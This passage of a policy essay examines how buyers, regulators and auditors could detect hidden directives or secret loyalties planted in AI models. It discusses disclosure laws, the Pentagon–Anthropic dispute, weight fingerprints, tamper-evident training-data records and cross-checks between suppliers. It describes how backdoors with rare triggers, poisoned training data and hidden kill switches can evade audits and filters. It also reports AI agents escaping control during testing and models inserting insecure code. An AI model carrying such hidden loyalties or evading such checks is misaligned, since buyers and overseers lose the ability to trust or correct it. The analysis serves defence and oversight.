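The effect of each rule depends on who planted the directive. Suppose a model has a directive in its weights, and its developer files all the required documents on the day of release. "Honest ignorance" in the table means that the developer leaves the directive out of the documents because nobody responsible for them knows about it. The last column covers a model without a planted directive.

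| Document | Leaders planted it | One employee planted it | An outsider poisoned the data | Nobody planted one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU training-data summary** | Possibly true, but too general to show the directive | Honest ignorance | Honest ignorance, though the list may include the poisoned source | True |
| **EU documentation and Model Report** | False or misleading if it conceals the training that planted the directive | Honest ignorance | Honest ignorance | True |
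| **SB 53 risk summaries** | False if they hide a catastrophic risk; otherwise true, with no duty to mention the directive | Honest ignorance | Honest ignorance | True |
| **Answers to federal buyers** | False if the directive is ideological and the company denies it; otherwise possibly true | Honest ignorance | Honest ignorance | True |
| **Voluntary policy** | False if it promises neutrality | Honest ignorance | Honest ignorance | True about the company's aims |

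No column contains a true disclosure of the directive. Leaders who planted one have a reason to hide it, and in the next two cases the company itself has nothing to disclose. Even in the last column, the policy may not describe the model accurately, because training can produce a bias by accident. DeepSeek could have truthfully denied deliberately making R1 write insecure code if, as CrowdStrike suspects, the behavior was a side effect of political training.

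A disclosure is more likely to be accurate if the directive is in a system prompt. If a company automatically published whatever prompt it was using, an employee's secret edit would become public within minutes.

The threat of a penalty can change only the first column. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 models have a hidden directive, of which company leaders planted 20, single employees 30 and outsiders 50. A new law makes every company sign a statement that it knows of no such directive, and half of the guilty leaders refuse for fear of the penalty for lying. That leaves 9,990 signed statements, 90 of them for models with a directive. A buyer who insists on a signed statement reduces the risk of getting such a model from 1% to 0.9%. If all the guilty leaders refused, the risk would still be 0.8%. The law would be more useful if leaders had planted a larger share of the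 directives.

Illinois's law takes effect in January 2027, and from January 2028 it requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification.

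The required audit checks compliance. An auditor who interviewed staff and compared records with published claims might expose a lie by the leadership. The auditor could also find weak control over who can change the weights, and finding it would make an employee's attack easier to prevent. But the audit wouldn't reveal a directive already in the weights unless the auditor also tested the model. State laws of this kind may not last. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override them, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft bill would also create a duty of care for AI companies.

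### What the documents leave out

SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from published documents, along with details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years. Leaders hiding a directive could redact mention of the relevant training run as a trade secret, and readers could not tell this from an ordinary redaction. An investigator might later obtain the unredacted version, but the law does not require developers to keep the training data or logs, which would be more useful.

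Summaries of training data are too coarse to reveal poisoned documents. An attacker may need only a few hundred documents, as in Souly and colleagues' experiment. If those documents were on a large code-sharing site, the EU summary would list the site but not the documents. If they were scattered over many small sites, those sites would probably fall outside the top 10% of sites that it lists. A summary could have confirmed that DeepSeek R1 was trained on public code, but not the disputed claim that it was trained on Pliny the Liberator's collection of jailbreaks.

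Models also change after their developers file the documents. SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version, but each developer sets out in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. A small round of fine-tuning could add a directive without meeting that standard. A developer can also change a system prompt in minutes, so a report written at release can be out of date the same day. The budget office suggests that agencies consider asking for updated disclosures when a vendor adds new components, but it doesn't require them to.

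Makers of derived models often know too little to disclose much. SB 53 counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold. Fine-tuning another company's model would rarely take that much, so SB 53 probably wouldn't apply to most companies that build products this way. In the EU, under the open-source exemption, makers of smaller open models don't have to give these companies technical documentation. The budget office acknowledges a similar problem with resellers, whose answers depend on how willing the original developer is to cooperate. Agencies can still ask a reseller to disclose its own prompts, filters and fine-tuning.

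### The case for disclosure

The rules still have some use despite these gaps. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the laws in California, New York and Illinois, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Once a company has to publish its commitments, outsiders can check whether it keeps them. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish for its models. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this may have broken SB 53, which penalises large developers that don't follow their own frameworks.

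False statements can also create liability under older laws. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, citing state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled customers and the public when it claimed to test its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. If the state wins on this point, a company that publishes a false policy about hidden directives could face a similar claim, even if no AI law required the policy.

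According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. It allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, investigators can use legal powers to get a count of incidents quite quickly, but have to wait much longer for the records needed to understand each one.

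Whistleblowers matter most when leaders planted the directive, because leaders usually need engineers to carry out the training. Suppose 20 engineers know about it, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If legal protection raises each engineer's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report rises to about 64%. This assumes that the engineers decide independently, and leaders would probably choose people they trusted. Legal protection does little when one employee plants the directive alone and tells nobody.

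SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and leave any officer accused in a report out of the quarterly briefings on it. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that late amendments narrowed, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who prepares training data and notices something odd might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law could still apply. The EU's AI Office has opened a secure channel for people who work with AI providers, and another for companies that build on their models.

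Disclosure also lets people object to a directive. For example, critics learned of Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 only because the company had described them in its safety document. After the critics objected, Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible.

### Open and secret loyalties

Kwon and colleagues argue in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that secret loyalties need technical solutions because they are designed to evade oversight, while governance might be able to deal with open ones.

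The four cases mostly support this distinction. If an outsider or a lone employee planted the directive, penalties for false statements can't make the company disclose what it doesn't know, and somebody has to find the directive in the data, the logs or the model. The distinction is less clear when the company's leaders are responsible, because the engineers who trained the directive into the model know about it even if the public doesn't. A whistleblower or a subpoena could expose it even if every technical audit failed.

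*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises developers to restrict and verify access to training systems, including access by executives, and to test their models for loyalty to particular principals. A law could require companies to report the results of those tests, including which principals they tested for and how often the same tests detected loyalties that researchers had planted. A company that didn't know whether its model had a hidden loyalty would then at least have to test for one. Publishing the exact methods could help an attacker train a model that passes, so companies might have to give those details to a regulator in confidence.

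## What can a buyer or a government check for itself?

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over who decides how the US military may use Claude. Anthropic's terms banned using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to allow every lawful use. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The lawsuits that followed raised the question of what a supplier can still do to an AI model after handing it over to a buyer.

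### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

At first, government lawyers warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable its technology" or alter the model's behaviour before or during military operations, in a March filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo that the military would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

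Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government offered nothing to rebut Anthropic's evidence. Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it can't access or alter the model, shut it down or see what people ask it. The deployed model doesn't change on its own either. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations.

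The government then changed its argument. Its lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and that the danger was an updated model that Anthropic had "poisoned", that is, one with a hidden directive in its weights. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's black-box model, so trust was the only thing that set Anthropic apart.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under the narrower law, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She held that this law covers secret acts, not open contract disputes, and she found no basis for suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. She also ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

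On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read this law to cover any manipulation that denies the buyer a function, whatever the motive. The judges saw "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but noted that the company shapes every new version through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts.

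On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree. Until then, only one of the two designations stands.

Neither ruling rests on evidence of a hidden directive in Claude. Anthropic's two bans were stated openly in the contract, and the Pentagon could read them before deciding whether to buy.

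### What custody of the weights settles

A buyer that keeps the weights on its own isolated servers controls all later changes to them. Nobody at the supplier can edit the system prompt, as someone at xAI did with Grok, or replace the model without telling the buyer. The buyer's own staff and contractors still can, so the risk of tampering after delivery comes from them instead of the supplier's staff.

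Custody does not protect against behaviour trained into the model before delivery. A model with fixed weights can still start to behave differently when its input changes. In *Sleeper Agents*, for example, the year in the prompt activated one of the backdoors. In principle, a supplier could train a model to stop working under some condition, which would act as a kill switch even on a server with no outside connection. It would trigger when the condition arose or when somebody got the right text into the model's input.

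Anthropic's evidence about access therefore answers the government's original claim but not its later one, which the Pentagon has to address by testing the model. Its evaluators give each new version prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare the answers with those from earlier models and from people. Judge Lin noted that the government never explained why this would fail to catch hidden biases. It could have pointed out that ordinary tests will probably miss a directive with a rare trigger. But that is true of every supplier's model, so it would be a better reason to test all of them more strictly than to ban one.

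Unlike most customers, the Pentagon could also run white-box audits with the weights on its own servers, if its contracts allowed this.

Each new version of a model has to be checked again. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI in three months' time would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. A buyer can refuse an update until it has finished testing, but it will be using an older model in the meantime. If a supplier releases a version every three months and the buyer tests each one for two months, the model in use will always be between two and five months old.

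### Fingerprints of the weights

A buyer also needs to know that the model on its servers is the one it tested. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, can show this. It is a short string computed from a file, and a common method called SHA-256 produces 256 bits from a file of any size. The check has four steps:

1. The testers compute the fingerprint of the exact files they tested.
2. They sign the fingerprint digitally and store it where the people who run the servers can't change it.
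3. Whenever a server loads the model, separate software computes the fingerprint of the files on that server.
4. If the two fingerprints match, the files are the same. If they differ, the software blocks the model.

This works because changing a single bit of a file produces an unrelated fingerprint. Anyone replacing the tested model would need an altered file with the same fingerprint, and each attempt has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing one, or 1 in 10⁷⁷.

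A dishonest supplier has an easier task because it can prepare both files. It could make many trivial variations of a clean model and a doctored one, then look for a clean version and a doctored version with the same fingerprint. This would take roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second, so the fingerprint is safe against the supplier too.

But the fingerprint is calculated only from the bits that make up the weights, so it doesn't show how the model behaves. A model with a secret loyalty also has a valid fingerprint. If the testers missed a directive in the files, a match confirms only that these are the same files they tested, with the directive still in them.

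A fingerprint also covers only the files used to compute it. The buyer has to check any adapter, system prompt and harness separately. Saved memories are harder to protect this way because they are supposed to change.

Customers who use a model over the internet can't do the third step because they don't have the files. The provider could send them the correct fingerprint while running a different model. These customers need someone they trust to inspect the servers.

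Banerjee and Aarne consider fingerprints the most promising defence against a swapped model. They suggest that developers sign their checkpoints and verify them at each stage. If the file that enters fine-tuning doesn't match the one that came out of pretraining, somebody has changed it. They worry less about crude edits, such as setting many weights to zero, because developers routinely save checkpoints and record how well each one predicts text, so a sudden drop in performance would stand out.

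### Records of the training data

Fingerprints can also protect a record of what a model learned from. The developer divides the training data into batches, in the order in which the model sees them, and computes a fingerprint for each:

$$
h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, d_i)
$$

Here $H$ is the fingerprint function, $d_i$ is batch number $i$, and $\Vert$ means that the two strings are joined end to end. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, and therefore on all the earlier batches. If someone at the company later deletes 250 poisoned documents from batch 500, the fingerprint of that batch and all later fingerprints change. If the company gave the final fingerprint to a regulator when training ended, the regulator can detect the deletion without having held a copy of the data.

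Such a record is called tamper-evident, because it exposes changes but can't prevent them. An auditor could use it in several ways:

- Confirm that the data the company hands over is the data in the record. Without this check, leaders who had planted a directive could give auditors a cleaned copy.
- Search for the cause after an incident. A record of DeepSeek R1's training data could show whether it contained Pliny the Liberator's jailbreaks.
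- Find batches that nobody approved, if the record also lists where each batch came from and who added it.
- Train two small models, one with a suspicious batch and one without, and compare them.

The record doesn't show that the data is harmless. A perfect record of the poisoned data in *Phantom Transfer* would contain only innocent-looking answers.

The training record may also be incomplete, since an insider could train the model on a batch without recording it. An auditor could test for this by starting from a saved checkpoint, repeating the next stretch of training with the recorded data, and comparing the result with the next saved checkpoint. A large difference would suggest that something was missing. But repeated training runs rarely match exactly, so the auditor would have to tolerate small differences and might miss a small amount of unrecorded training.

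The text would be fairly easy to store. At about four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. It would be harder to build systems that capture every source, including data that models generate during training. In a note for Forethought, Davidson recommends particular caution with model-generated data, because an attacker with access to the half-trained model could use that model to produce poisoned data that looks harmless. He adds that companies may have to start building these systems well before they need them.

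### Davidson's three situations

Davidson sorts companies into three situations, which he calls Plans A, B and C, by how well their security supports the search for a directive. Companies audit their models in all three.

| Situation | Protection besides audits | What defenders can do | Davidson's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | Nobody can swap the deployed model, and the company tracks all training data | Filter the data before training, and search it afterwards to guide the audits | Defenders have a strong advantage |
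| **Plan B** | Nobody can swap the deployed model | Audit the model without a reliable record of its data, and try to remove or override unknown triggers | Probably not enough in the long run |
| **Plan C** | None that is reliable | Improve security, since better audits can't help | Highest risk, and probably where leading companies were in January 2026 |

One proposed defence is a master password. The developer trains the model to misbehave when it sees any of several passwords, but to ignore them all when the prompt also contains the master password. The developer then includes the master password in every prompt in real use, hoping it will also block an attacker's unknown password. This is a proposed experiment, and nobody knows whether the master password would work against a password it wasn't trained to override.

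Even Plan A can fail if an attacker can test poisoned data against the company's filter, so the company may need to keep the filter's details as secret as those of its audits.

Davidson suspected that companies were still in Plan C. He thought they would more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time a catastrophic attack became possible, because AI could do much of the engineering, but he expected Plan B if superhuman AI came within a few years.

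A buyer with its own copy of the weights can take some precautions without waiting for the supplier. The Pentagon could reach something like Plan B for its copy by fingerprinting the model it tested and controlling its own servers, even if the supplier remained in Plan C. It couldn't reach Plan A alone, because only the developer can record the training data as training happens.

The buyer should also ask which model others have audited. The Pentagon uses Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work, so it can learn only a limited amount about its own models from an audit of the public version of Claude.

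### Checking one supplier against another

A buyer can also give the same task to models from several companies and have them check each other's work. Dave Banerjee recommends this to a government that suspects one company's model has a secret loyalty. The same attacker is unlikely to have infiltrated every company, so checks by Gemini and GPT should reveal whether a secret loyalty has affected Claude's work.

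Cross-checks don't require anyone to guess the trigger. An auditor has to invent conversations that might activate a directive, but cross-checks use real tasks, which contain the trigger whenever the directive acts. They are most useful for work that a second model can verify, such as code. If one model inserts a security flaw, another may find it regardless of why it was inserted.

Comparisons between models work less well when a question has more than one good answer. Suppose three models disagree about the best hotel in 10% of cases, and a directive alters one answer in 10,000. Among 10,000 questions, a reviewer would find about 1,000 ordinary disagreements and one caused by the directive. The reviewer would do better to sort the disagreements by who benefits. If one model recommends the same hotel chain in an unusually large share of its disagreements, the reviewer has a reason to investigate.

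Cross-checks also make the buyer pay for each task two or three times. A model that checks other models' work may itself be compromised.

Banerjee's argument depends on the models being independent, which can fail in three ways:

- **Common data.** Several developers may collect the same poisoned public text, so an outsider could affect all their models without infiltrating any company.
- **Distillation and shared ancestors.** Two products may come from the same base model, as Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 do, or one model may have learned from another's outputs. The preferences in *Phantom Transfer* even passed between models from different companies.
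- **One dominant supplier.** If one company's model is far ahead of the rest, the others may be unable to judge its work. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead in this way, and he therefore considers cross-checks worthwhile but not sufficient.

The military has already been in a version of the third position. According to the Washington Examiner, Claude was once the only model the military used for sensitive intelligence and combat operations, so it had no second model to compare with in that work. The Pentagon has since made agreements with OpenAI and xAI, but by excluding Anthropic it has lost a model it could have used to check theirs.

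How a buyer combines the models' answers also matters. If one recommendation out of three is enough to act, a single compromised model can trigger a bad decision, and if all three must agree, it can block a good one. A majority vote prevents both, as long as the other two models are sound and don't make the same mistake.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Most buyers don't have a model's weights or training records, so they have to rely on someone who does. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given access similar to an employee's to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

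OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements the company made in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Employee-level access could be very useful for finding a planted directive. Unlike an outside tester who only sends prompts, evaluators with this access might be able to compare the deployed files with the audited ones, read the logs of who changed the training data, and talk to the engineers whose help dishonest leaders would need to plant a directive.

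But assessors with access to a company may not search its models for a hidden directive. Each of OpenAI's assessors works within an agreed scope, so a search is guaranteed only if that scope includes one. METR's staff at Anthropic have wide access, but six people can examine only a small part of what a large AI company does. A report on whether a model is dangerous, or whether the company monitors its agents well, could be accurate without covering secret loyalties.

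Buyers could therefore ask more specific questions, such as whether the evaluators tested for loyalty to particular people, including the company's own executives. They could also ask whether the evaluators had access to the full training records or only the parts the company selected, and whether they checked that customers get the model they examined. A useful report would include the answers, even with the methods redacted.

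### The proposals in *AI Integrity*

Banerjee and Aarne argue that the market won't pay for enough of this work. A company loses revenue as soon as its service goes down, but a hidden directive may cost it nothing until someone finds it. They want the US government to take four steps.

The most direct check is to stage attacks as a test. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' infrastructure, and private security firms would try to poison leading models. This could show how well the defences work in practice, which a written policy cannot. It would be expensive, because a realistic test requires training and auditing large poisoned models. Companies would also have to let intelligence agencies attack their systems, and some may be reluctant after the dispute with Anthropic.

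They also want NIST, the US standards agency, to write voluntary security guidance for every stage of a model's development. The guidance would cost little to write, but following it can be expensive, and the companies with the weakest security are free to ignore it. A government could give companies a reason to follow it by buying only from those that do.

Their third proposal is a centre where AI companies and security agencies share information about threats. This would help most with poisoned public text. If one developer found planted documents, the others could remove them before their own training runs, making the same directive less likely to appear in several models. To take part, companies would have to tell competitors and the government about attacks they might prefer to keep quiet.

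Finally, they recommend new programmes at the government's advanced research agencies, run by three new managers. One would work on detecting subverted models, another on securing AI infrastructure, and the third on limiting the harm a compromised model can do. Research like this could improve auditors' current weak methods, but it offers little to an agency that has to choose a model this year.

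These proposals do not cover some important cases. Banerjee and Aarne limit them to the most advanced models to spare smaller developers the cost. This excludes many derived models, even though a company that fine-tunes an open model can plant a directive in its own product. The proposals also depend heavily on company leaders cooperating. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. Leaders who had planted a directive would therefore be well placed to limit what could be checked under a voluntary programme.

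A government that wanted a model to have a secret loyalty would have little reason to report it, and Banerjee's list of people whom such a loyalty might serve includes senior US officials. Banerjee and Aarne also acknowledge that official assessments of political bias can easily become politicised. Buyers in other countries, and citizens who distrust their own government, would have more reason for confidence if several unconnected evaluators examined the same model and each published the model's fingerprint with their results.
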